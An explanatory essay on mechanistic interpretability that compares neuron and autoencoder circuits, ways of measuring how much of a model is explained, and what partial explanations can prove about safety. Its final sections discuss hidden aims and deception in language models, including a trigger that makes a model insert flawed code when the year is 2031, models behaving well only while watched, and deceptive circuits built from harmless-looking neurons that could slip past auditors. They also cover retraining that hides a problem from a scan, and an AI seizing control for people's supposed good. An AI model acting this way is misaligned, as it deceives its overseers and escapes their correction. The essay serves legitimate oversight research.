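Arora and colleagues made this comparison for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In some sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. The score was the difference between the model's logits for the two verb forms. A logit is the raw number a model gives a token before converting it to a probability.

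To test a circuit, the researchers kept its units and set all the other units of the same kind to their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

where the baseline is the score with every unit at its average. If the full model scores 5, the baseline is 0 and the circuit scores 4.5, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their averages. If the remaining units then score 0.5, they retain 10 per cent of the behaviour, and a perfect circuit would leave nothing. Small circuits that do well on both tests show that the task depends on few units.

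Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they were, partly because they used the feed-forward block's output instead of its neurons. Each number in the output combines contributions from all the layer's neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

The rest of the gap came from how researchers chose the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's importance by gradually changing its activation and measuring the effect on the score at each step. It takes several passes through the model and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for the sentence in question, so that one backward pass is enough to estimate every unit's importance:

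importance = (activation on the original sentence − activation on the changed sentence) × gradient of the score

RelP halves the gradient for gated neurons. Even with the nonlinear part fixed, a gated neuron's activation is the product of two quantities that both depend on the running state, so adding their effects would count the activation twice.

With this method, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200, or less than 0.05 per cent of Llama's neurons, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller at the same quality, even though the researchers included the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a unit. The result also held when they chose the neurons without using the changed sentences. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons were competitive with features, and a larger autoencoder did not produce noticeably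 smaller circuits.

This removes one of the main arguments for replacing neurons with features, at least for this task. It doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning, because a neuron can be essential to a grammatical choice and still do other things in other contexts. A small number of neurons can also have many connections. When Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 most important neurons and removed the weaker connections between them, they still needed about 100,000 connections to keep just over 80 per cent of the behaviour.

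### From Dallas to Austin

The paper's second case study comes closer to an explanation. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could find the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier found these steps in a different model, using a type of learned feature. Arora and colleagues looked for them in Llama's neurons.

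For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. They chose 23 that had particularly meaningful automatic descriptions from Choi and colleagues, and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups in the Anthropic study. Some labels fit loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un".

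The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 that they chose for that group. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way consistent with the group's label. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer.

Arora and colleagues also tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions, scaling its activation from zero to twice its normal value. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in their tasks on GPT-2 XL. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also selected neurons differently. Huang and colleagues chose neurons by their explanations, whereas Arora and colleagues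 first found neurons that affected the answer and then read their descriptions.

These tests are good evidence that neurons can represent intermediate steps of reasoning, and that their descriptions can help researchers find those steps. They are weaker evidence that the descriptions explain the whole circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and left out the other 234, or 91 per cent. Working with neurons avoids training an autoencoder, but even a one-line question about Dallas leaves hundreds of neurons to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many for a person to interpret easily.

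## If most neurons have an explanation, how much of the model's behaviour is explained?

Arora and colleagues' circuit for one question about Dallas contained 257 neurons, and labelling each of them would still not show how they produce "Austin" together. Whole models have the same problem. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. That is a percentage of neuron poles, so it doesn't follow that anyone can explain 90 per cent of what the model does.

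| Denominator | What counts as explained | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Neurons with an explanation that passes a test | Attention, and how much each neuron matters |
| Weights | Weights that belong to explained parts | How much each weight matters |
| Contribution | What explained neurons add to the running state | How later layers use it |
| Prediction loss | How well the model predicts using only its explained part | Rare behaviour |
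| Behaviours | Prompts or tasks with a satisfactory account | Prompts and tasks that nobody tried |

### Neurons, weights and contributions

GPT-2 XL has about 1.56 billion weights, and its architecture determines where they are.

| Part of GPT-2 XL | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks | 983 million | 63% |
| Attention | 492 million | 32% |
| Embeddings (the vectors for tokens and their positions) | 82 million | 5% |

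Perfect explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would leave more than a third of the model's weights unexplained, including those used for attention. Without attention, the model would have to predict each next word from the current word alone.

In Qwen3-32B, the feed-forward blocks hold about 77 per cent of the 32.8 billion weights. Each neuron in these blocks has the same number of weights, so full explanations of 90 per cent of the neurons would cover about 69 per cent of the model's weights.

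Some weights matter far more than others, though, and so do some neurons. We could instead measure how much each neuron adds to the running state, which is the size of its activation times the length of its output vector. Suppose a layer has ten neurons. Nine have explanations and contribute 5 units each, while the tenth has no explanation and contributes 55. Then

share explained by count = 9 / 10 = 90 per cent

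share explained by contribution = (9 × 5) / (9 × 5 + 55) = 45 per cent

It is unclear whether the unexplained neurons in real models tend to be the ones with the largest effects. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on that firing and the more precisely they could describe it. This is encouraging, but it compares strong firings with weak ones, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on the 2 to 4 per cent of poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand. Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant autoencoder features were slightly harder to explain than the rest.

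Contributions can also cancel. If two explained neurons add 10 units each in exactly opposite directions and an unexplained one adds 1 unit, the explained share is 20/21, or 95 per cent, but the unexplained neuron produces the layer's entire net effect.

### How much depends on combinations

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, and Neel Nanda have argued that understanding a model requires explaining how its neurons combine. If 100 neurons are active on a token, they form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Labelling each of the 100 neurons would not explain how any pair works together.

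The Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example of Nanda's concern. A neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Both labels could be correct without making anyone who read them suspect the plan.

The arithmetic behind such a case is simple. Let a be 1 when the first neuron fires and b be 1 when the second does, and suppose that a neuron in a later layer has the activation

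ReLU(a + b − 1)

A later layer's response might be 1 if two earlier neurons both fire and 0 otherwise. When both are firing, removing either one reduces the response from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for 100 per cent of the effect, and their shares add up to 200 per cent. If the later layer instead responds fully to either neuron alone, removing one changes nothing when both are firing. Their shares then add up to 0 per cent, although the model needs at least one of them. Measuring one neuron at a time can't reveal either arrangement.

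In a reply that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says that as researchers label more of a network, "every explanation is tightly constrained by everything around it". He compares the process to a jigsaw or a crossword. If someone labels a neuron "socks", the weights show which later neurons it pushes up or down. If those neurons have labels such as "laundry" and "feet", the labels support each other, while a strong connection to "tax law" would suggest that one of the labels is wrong or incomplete. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about most.

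This also makes the 4,950 pairs less of a problem. A pair matters only if some later part of the model responds to it, and if that part is a neuron, it will have its own label. The modes that Tigges and colleagues describe already cover some combinations, because they take a neuron's neighbours into account.

However, labels come from text that researchers have run through the model. If socks and pointed objects never occur together in that text, the later neuron's response to the pair won't appear in its label. Labels can also be consistent with one another and still be wrong. A fair test of Cammarata's reply would be to hide some neurons' labels and measure how well researchers can recover them from the neighbours' labels and the weights. He accepts that it is an open question how much of a model's behaviour depends on combinations.

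Explanations of single neurons may leave a lot of the model's behaviour unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million neuron poles, and a model of this size probably knows many more facts than that. If nearly every pole has one job, most of these facts can't have a pole of their own, so the model must store them in combinations of neurons or in attention.

Shone and Dunlap studied this by looking at how a model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Both results support Cammarata's view, because if people can understand the pieces of a fact, and those pieces keep their meaning across layers, they can at least hope to understand the combination.

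### Testing whole groups of neurons

If a group of neurons is small enough, researchers can test every subset of it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for groups of seven to nine neurons that work together on one task. The researchers took 100 prompts on which the whole group was necessary for the model's prediction and sufficient to produce it. They then kept each subset in turn, along with some neurons that are always on, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from the original.

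One group of nine neurons, spread over nine layers, makes the model choose correctly between "there is" and "there are". The group has 2⁹ = 512 subsets. In their results, the researchers mark the subsets that keep one particular neuron in layer 19, which suggests that it matters more than the others. For a group that adds the plural "s", they mark the subsets that keep two particular neurons, both in the first two layers. Labels for the individual neurons wouldn't have suggested which ones matter more.

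The method can't handle much larger groups, because the number of subsets doubles with each added neuron. A group of 20 has about a million, and the 100 active neurons in the earlier example have about 10³⁰.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also tests every subset of a group of neurons, using questions in ordinary language and models from three families. It finds that more than one subset can be sufficient for the same answer. Someone who explained every neuron in one of these subsets might think they had explained the answer, even though the model could also reach it through another subset.

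The same study reports that two standard ways of removing a neuron gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. One sets the neuron to zero, and the other gives it a value from a different prompt. The neuron may rarely be zero in that context, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with the behaviour being studied. A value from another prompt may still carry some of the information that was meant to be removed. The share of a behaviour that a group of neurons explains can therefore depend on the removal method, which is seldom reported with the percentage.

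### Running the model on what researchers have recovered

We can replace part of the model with a simplified version and measure how much worse the model predicts text, which avoids adding up separate effects. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) did this for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the running state at one point in the model, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of that state. With this replacement, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

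Many other studies report a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss without the part − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the part − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 10 when researchers remove the part, and is 2.2 when they use the reconstruction instead. Loss recovered is 7.8/8, or 97.5 per cent, but the remaining gap represents a lot of training compute. A model improves quickly early in training, and later improvements take far more compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that each doubling of training compute lowered the loss of their language models by about 3.4 per cent. At that rate, a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 is equivalent to training the model with about a seventh of the compute.

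The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues in his online notes, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that this percentage misleads readers about scale. He points out that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. At the 2020 rate, the first increase corresponds to about 315 times less compute and the second to about eight times less.

Bushnaq also argues that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90 per cent, and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. This is possible because common features account for most of the reduction in loss. If ten common features each lowered a model's loss by 0.1 and 990 rare ones each lowered it by 0.0001, an autoencoder that captured only the common features would recover 91 per cent of the total reduction with 1 per cent of the features.

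Tigges and colleagues measured a 2.9 per cent rise in loss after removing the weakest expert-neuron activations. By the same conversion, at the 2020 rate, this is like training with about 1.8 times less compute. The true figure could be higher, because no amount of training brings the loss to zero, and further improvements take more compute as a model nears the lowest possible loss.

Neither experiment measures how much of the model anyone understands. An autoencoder can rebuild a running state from 16 million features even if nobody has read any of them, and removing weak activations leaves strong ones that may or may not have good explanations. Replacing the features with predictions from written explanations would almost certainly raise the loss further than the reconstruction already does.

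OpenAI has since tried to make the model itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Circuit size is a clear measure of how much of the model a task needs, but this method gives it only for tasks that the researchers chose, and only in models that take more compute to train than ordinary models of similar ability.

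### Dark matter

Interpretability researchers use the term "dark matter" for what their autoencoders miss. Chris Olah introduced the comparison in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), after his team trained an autoencoder that found 13 million features in a Claude model. Some of these were for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops there and about which streets intersect. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, so the model probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder found, or over a billion.

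Olah suggests that rare features could be the vast majority of all features, although individually less important, and that those below a certain frequency may be effectively impossible to find. The explained features would then be close to zero per cent of the total, even if they accounted for nearly all of the model's performance on ordinary text.

His estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead represent a shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, much as Shone and Dunlap's facts are spread over neurons with related meanings. There would then be fewer missing features and more combinations to explain. Another note in the same Anthropic update gives some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, though it was unclear whether this fully explained why single features missed examples of their topic.

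*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) examines the error left after subtracting an autoencoder's reconstruction from the real activations. About half of this error was a linear function of the original activations. The other half seemed to contain fewer features that the autoencoder had yet to learn, which is evidence that it is different in kind. It still accounted for a proportional share of the increase in the model's loss.

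They also found that larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, which makes it less likely that adding features will remove the error. Also using the autoencoders of earlier layers reduced the nonlinear part of the error more than a better way of choosing features did.

Neurons have no dark matter of this kind, because a feed-forward block's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions and a constant, with no reconstruction error. This is an advantage of working with neurons, but researchers still miss some of the model's behaviour. Whatever they miss is in the unexplained neurons, weak activations, the ways neurons combine, and attention.

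### The share of prompts with a satisfying explanation

We can also count the behaviours that have an explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to individual prompts, including the question about Dallas that Arora and colleagues later studied. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

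The researchers first trained a second network whose features imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. For each prompt, they used these features to draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer. The graph also has error nodes for what the features fail to reproduce. They then removed weak connections, grouped features with similar meanings, and tested the result by changing features in the original model.

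The researchers judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying, and they didn't choose the prompts at random. The figure of a quarter therefore describes their experience and isn't an estimate for all the prompts that Claude receives. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also took the attention patterns from the original run as given, so the graphs don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

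The imitation did much worse when it had to run without error nodes or borrowed attention patterns. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested this on a smaller 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods. The version built from features chose the same next token as the original model on about half of the prompts.

Anthropic released tools for drawing these graphs to other researchers in May 2025 and later extended the method to show which features cause the model to attend where it does. The extension fills one of the gaps but doesn't provide a new success rate. Researchers also disagree about whether the second network is necessary. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, Ameisen and colleagues found neurons harder to interpret than their learned features, while Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons are just as small. *Through the Looking Glass*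 uses a control that would improve most such studies. It counts a set of components as important only if removing it changes the prediction, and it compares the effect with that of removing the same number of components at random.

A success rate for prompts also depends on who collects the prompts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's work, returns to the reasons Anthropic researchers gave in 2021 for studying mechanisms. Developers kept discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful abilities years after training a model, and the researchers hoped that understanding its mechanisms would let people anticipate such problems. If this is the aim, the most important prompts include ones nobody has thought of yet. Researchers could have a good explanation of a model's behaviour on 95 per cent of ordinary prompts without being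 able to explain what it does on these.

### Proving how well a model performs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs, without sampling prompts. If the explanation misses something important, the proof can guarantee only a low accuracy.

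Their models are tiny transformers with one attention layer and no neurons. Each reads a few numbers and outputs the largest. With four positions and 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, so a computer can try them all. This proves the model's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism, which is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. The researchers can then check properties of the weights that hold for many inputs at once.

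They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave a stronger guarantee. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee therefore together measure how good the explanation is, without anyone having to judge whether it is satisfying.

The main obstacle is that real weights contain many small deviations from the mechanism in the explanation, with no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose that 1,000 terms each differ from the explanation by at most 0.01. If the signs of these errors are random, they typically add up to about 0.3. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. In a model with many layers, these allowances grow until the proof guarantees nothing.

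*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to a layer with neurons. The model adds numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The researchers found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one from each neuron. Even a perfectly accurate description of what activates a single neuron would not reveal this. The result clearly supports Hilton and Nanda's argument, but it also supports Cammarata's optimism, since the researchers needed only one idea to explain all the neurons together.

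### Which measure comes closest

In principle, a proof comes closest to measuring how much of the model's behaviour is explained, because it covers every input and fails if the explanation leaves out something that matters. Nobody can yet produce a useful one for a model the size of GPT-2 XL, let alone Qwen3-32B. Counting explained neurons, at the other extreme, is easy and useful for planning further work, but we learn little about behaviour from it.

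Of the measures that researchers could use on a large model now, I'd choose prediction loss, measured after replacing neurons' activations with predictions from their written explanations rather than with an autoencoder's reconstruction. Tigges and colleagues have done this one neuron at a time. The next step would be to replace the activations of all the explained neurons at once and set the unexplained ones to their averages. The result would then include the effects of interactions between neurons and of errors that build up from layer to layer. Researchers should repeat the test with the explanations shuffled among neurons to see how much the explanations contribute.

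Even this figure would need careful reporting. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 8.0 when every neuron is fixed at its average activation, and is 2.6 when the neurons' activations are replaced with the values their explanations predict. Loss recovered is 5.4/6, or 90 per cent. At the 2020 rate, however, the model would have reached a loss of 2.6 with about 1/190 of the training compute. The compute figure is more informative because it compares the explained part with a weaker model that people could train and use. It should be reported with separate results for rare tasks, which barely affect the average loss.

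## What safety claims can a partly explained network support?

Suppose researchers find 40 neurons in a chatbot that fire when a user states an opinion. When they hold these neurons at their average activations, the share of answers that flatter the user falls from 30 to 5 per cent. Doing the same to 40 random neurons makes no difference. The researchers can reasonably claim that the 40 neurons contribute to the flattery. This claim doesn't depend on how many of the chatbot's other neurons they have explained, because it concerns only these 40.

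The chatbot's developer also wants to claim that nothing in the network pursues a hidden aim. That claim covers every neuron, every combination of neurons and every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. A single overlooked mechanism could make it false. Partial coverage can therefore support the claim that the network contains a particular mechanism, such as one that causes some flattery, without ruling out others.

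Claims of presence have limits too. The experiment doesn't show what causes the flattery in the remaining 5 per cent of answers, or what else the 40 neurons do. But its result depends very little on the neurons' labels. The measured drop from 30 to 5 per cent would still be valid if all 40 labels were wrong.

The same asymmetry appears when researchers measure single features. In their 2024 updates, Anthropic researchers define a feature's specificity as the chance that a concept is present when the feature is active, and its sensitivity as the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. If a feature has high specificity, its activity is good evidence that the concept is present. Concluding that the concept is absent because the feature is inactive requires high sensitivity, which the researchers had found harder to measure. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets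 of text, about 20 million tokens, for examples of each of four concepts. The search found too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure anything. Examples of a model acting on a hidden aim would presumably be much rarer.

### Listing every feature

One way to support a claim that something is absent from a network is to list all of the network's features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that researchers with such a list could go through it and begin to show that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. This plan is now known as enumerative safety. Its main attraction is that the list would come from the network itself, so it could reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

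Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later described the kind of claim he hoped for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it as the claim that a model has no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. A model that gave dangerous medical advice by mistake would not refute this claim, because it covers only deliberate behavior.

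The plan requires a complete list of features, but Olah himself has suggested that a large fraction may be too rare to find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the list was at most about 3 per cent complete.

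A list of neurons is complete by construction, unlike a list of features, but only in the sense that every neuron has an entry. The list leaves out attention, and the entries can still be wrong.

For safety, the worst error in an explanation is omitting a dangerous function. Even the best-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons missed about half of the text that made the neurons fire. A correct explanation can also fail to reveal a danger. For example, a model might write secure code in general but insert a flaw whenever the prompt gives the year as 2031. One of the neurons involved might be accurately labeled "four-digit years", but the danger would lie in what later layers do with the year.

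Elhage and colleagues also noted that a dangerous-looking feature may be harmless. A model needs some representation of lying to follow a detective story or warn someone about a scam, so we should expect any capable model to have features for deception. They suggested that instead of showing that a model lacks these features, researchers might show that the features take no part in certain circuits. This claim is more useful, but to support it, researchers would need to know how the features connect as well as have a list of them.

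### What a random sample of neurons can rule out

Checking a random sample is much less work than checking a complete list. Cammarata sampled 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL to test how many have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. Suppose a reviewer had instead examined the same 500 neurons for anything dangerous and found nothing.

If a share p of the model's neurons are dangerous, the chance that 500 random neurons include none of them is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

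p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.6 per cent

So at 95 per cent confidence, up to about 0.6 per cent of the neurons, or some 1,840, could still be dangerous. If more than that were dangerous, a sample of 500 would have included at least one over 95 per cent of the time.

The sample of 500 neurons could easily miss a small harmful circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues could control the choice between singular and plural verbs with a circuit of about 100 neurons. If GPT-2 XL contained one harmful circuit of that size, a sample of 500 would miss all 100 of its neurons about 85 per cent of the time.

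The table shows how many randomly chosen neurons a reviewer would need to check for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous neuron.

| Dangerous neurons in GPT-2 XL | Neurons to check | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291,840 | 95% |
| 10 | about 79,500 | 26% |
| 100 | about 9,070 | 3% |
| 1,840 | 500 | 0.16% |

Describing 9,070 neurons would cost a little over $400 at the 4.6 cents per neuron that Choi and colleagues spent on Llama, so cost is not the main obstacle.

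The harder problem is that these figures assume the reviewer recognizes every dangerous neuron in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only half, the bound doubles to 1.2 per cent, or about 3,670 neurons. If the reviewer recognizes only one in ten, it rises to 6 per cent, or more than 18,000. If the reviewer can't tell from any single neuron that it is part of something harmful, even checking all 307,200 would not rule anything out.

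Examining a random sample of neurons has one advantage over a behavioural test: a model might detect the test and act differently during it, but it can't predict which neurons will be sampled. It could escape notice only if its neurons looked harmless when examined.

### What the unexplained poles could contain

Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B implies that 2 to 4 per cent of its poles, or roughly 66,000 to 131,000, are not yet understood. If 100 poles were enough to control a behaviour, the poles not yet understood could contain between 650 and 1,300 separate circuits, and more if the circuits shared poles.

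Higher coverage would reduce the number, but slowly.

| Share of poles explained | Poles left unexplained | Separate 100-pole circuits that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 327,680 | 3,276 |
| 99% | 32,768 | 327 |
| 99.9% | 3,277 | 32 |
| 99.99% | 328 | 3 |

To leave fewer than 100 poles unexplained, researchers would have to explain more than 99.996 per cent of them.

These are upper limits on what could fit, not estimates of the chance that anything harmful is there. They depend on Cammarata's percentages being correct and typical of the whole model. The figure of 100 neurons comes from a simple grammatical choice in a different model. A strategy for deceiving people might need far more neurons, which would make it harder to hide in a small unexplained remainder.

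A harmful circuit is also unlikely to lie entirely within that remainder by chance. If 4 per cent of poles were unexplained at random, a circuit of 100 poles would have about 96 explained ones on average, and the chance that none were explained would be effectively zero. The circuit could be wholly unexplained only if the same thing made it both harmful and hard to explain. That might happen if it fired so rarely that researchers had no examples, if it used a concept that people have no word for, or if training had rewarded the model for evading the researchers' tools.

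The more realistic worry is therefore a circuit in which nearly every pole has a label and every label looks harmless. Deceiving an auditor might involve neurons for what the reader already knows, which a model also uses when it teaches; neurons for questions about the model's own behaviour, which it also uses when it describes its features to a customer; and neurons for a reassuring tone, which it also uses when it comforts someone. All three labels could be accurate. As with Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks, the harm would come from the combination, so no number of harmless labels for single neurons could rule it out.

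### A test that catches most problems

Amodei's case for interpretability does not require an explanation of every neuron. Training might unintentionally give a model a tendency to deceive people, and such a model could behave well whenever people were watching. Amodei compares relying on its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might be useful, but nobody would trust it, so he wants developers to look inside the model as well as observe its behaviour.

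Amodei's long-term goal is a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass the model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to correct what they found, and scan it again. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

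A test like this could support a claim of absence as a matter of probability. Suppose that we start by giving a model a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden aim. The scan would detect such an aim 90 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1 per cent

If the scan would detect half of all hidden aims, the chance falls only to 5.3 per cent. A clean result can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on the detection rate.

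To measure that rate, researchers need models that they know to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this is a serious barrier, because it is hard to test whether a detector would catch real strategic deception without examples that researchers are reasonably sure are genuine. Researchers can plant an aim in a model and see whether others find it, and Amodei cites one such exercise in which several teams succeeded. But a planted aim might be easier to find than one that developed throughout training.

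If developers retrain a model until a scan no longer finds a problem, they may have removed the problem, or they may have only changed it into a form that the scan doesn't detect. In the second case, the detection rate that researchers measured before the retraining would be too high. Developers could partly guard against this by saving some tests until the retraining is finished.

Neel Nanda, who once held a view close to Amodei's, argued against relying on interpretability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He believes interpretability is useful, but that neither it nor behavioural testing is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable".

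Several of Nanda's reasons concern what interpretability could miss. Current tools make errors, and nobody has a correct account of a large model to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd or half-learned rules alongside cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the cleaner part, but he is not certain. Even if they are, he asks whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough to rule deception out. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to show it tells us little.

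Amodei and Nanda apply different standards, which partly explains their apparent disagreement. A scan that found 90 per cent of hidden aims would meet Anthropic's target of detecting most problems but miss one in ten, a hundred times the failure rate Nanda has in mind. They disagree more clearly about whether interpretability can become a dependable test in its own right. Nanda sees it as one layer among several. For example, a probe that takes little compute could monitor every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a check that takes more compute, such as a second model that reads the first one's written reasoning. When a reader pointed to probes that had been 95 to 99 per cent accurate at detecting strategic deception, Nanda replied that he'd be shocked if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on new models and unfamiliar situations.

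The page for Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda gives the example of a method that picks up 90 per cent of concepts 90 per cent of the time. Such a method would detect 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases and miss 19 per cent. Suppose developers add a behavioural test that detects 80 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, they both miss 0.19 × 0.2 = 3.8 per cent of cases, which is still far above 0.1 per cent. If they fail on the same cases, they still miss 19 per cent. Nanda therefore values interpretability for making different mistakes from behavioural tests, even where it isn't more accurate.

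A reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could build a system from that part alone and would not need to show that the remaining 0.1 per cent was harmless. One objection in the replies was that existing explanations account for more like 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts of models that they address. Another was that nobody knows what might emerge from combining many parts that each make sense, so a system built only from explained parts could still be harmful.

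By December 2025, Nanda had moved his team at Google DeepMind away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he argued for choosing methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks related to safety, and noted that a simple method can beat a complicated one.

### Mapping the network before looking for deception

Cammarata thinks researchers should keep trying to understand whole networks. His jigsaw argument applies to safety too, because someone searching for deception among unexplained neurons has few labelled neighbours to work from.

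He also doubts that "deception" is the right thing to look for. He thinks it is a useful starting point, but that the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers will discover only by looking. A model might bluff in a card game, play a character, flatter a user or leave an awkward fact out of a report. People could call all of these deception, but the model might use quite different neurons for each. A detector trained on false statements could easily miss the omission, because every sentence in the report is true.

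This is a good argument about what to do first, but a search can find only what the searcher has defined. Another reader of Nanda's essay gives the example of a model that might take control from people because it had concluded that this was best for them. A search for malice in its neurons would find none. A map of the network would at least include the relevant neurons, although researchers would still have to recognize the danger in labels such as "keeping people from harm".

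However, the argument doesn't remove the gap between showing that something is present in a network and showing that it is absent. A fuller map would correct some labels and show more connections, and enumerative safety needs both. But the map Cammarata describes still has tens of thousands of blank poles. He also calls the idea that mapping a network's own mechanisms might be most of what we need highly speculative. Researchers who have to decide whether to release a model next month can't wait for the map, so they will have to search for particular dangers anyway.

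Some readers hoped for much more. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball writes that if researchers solved interpretability, they could turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deceiving, and keep a near-perfect brain scan running while people used the model. He also warns that Cammarata may be wrong about the discovery or about what it means. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, would have to lower his estimate of that risk.

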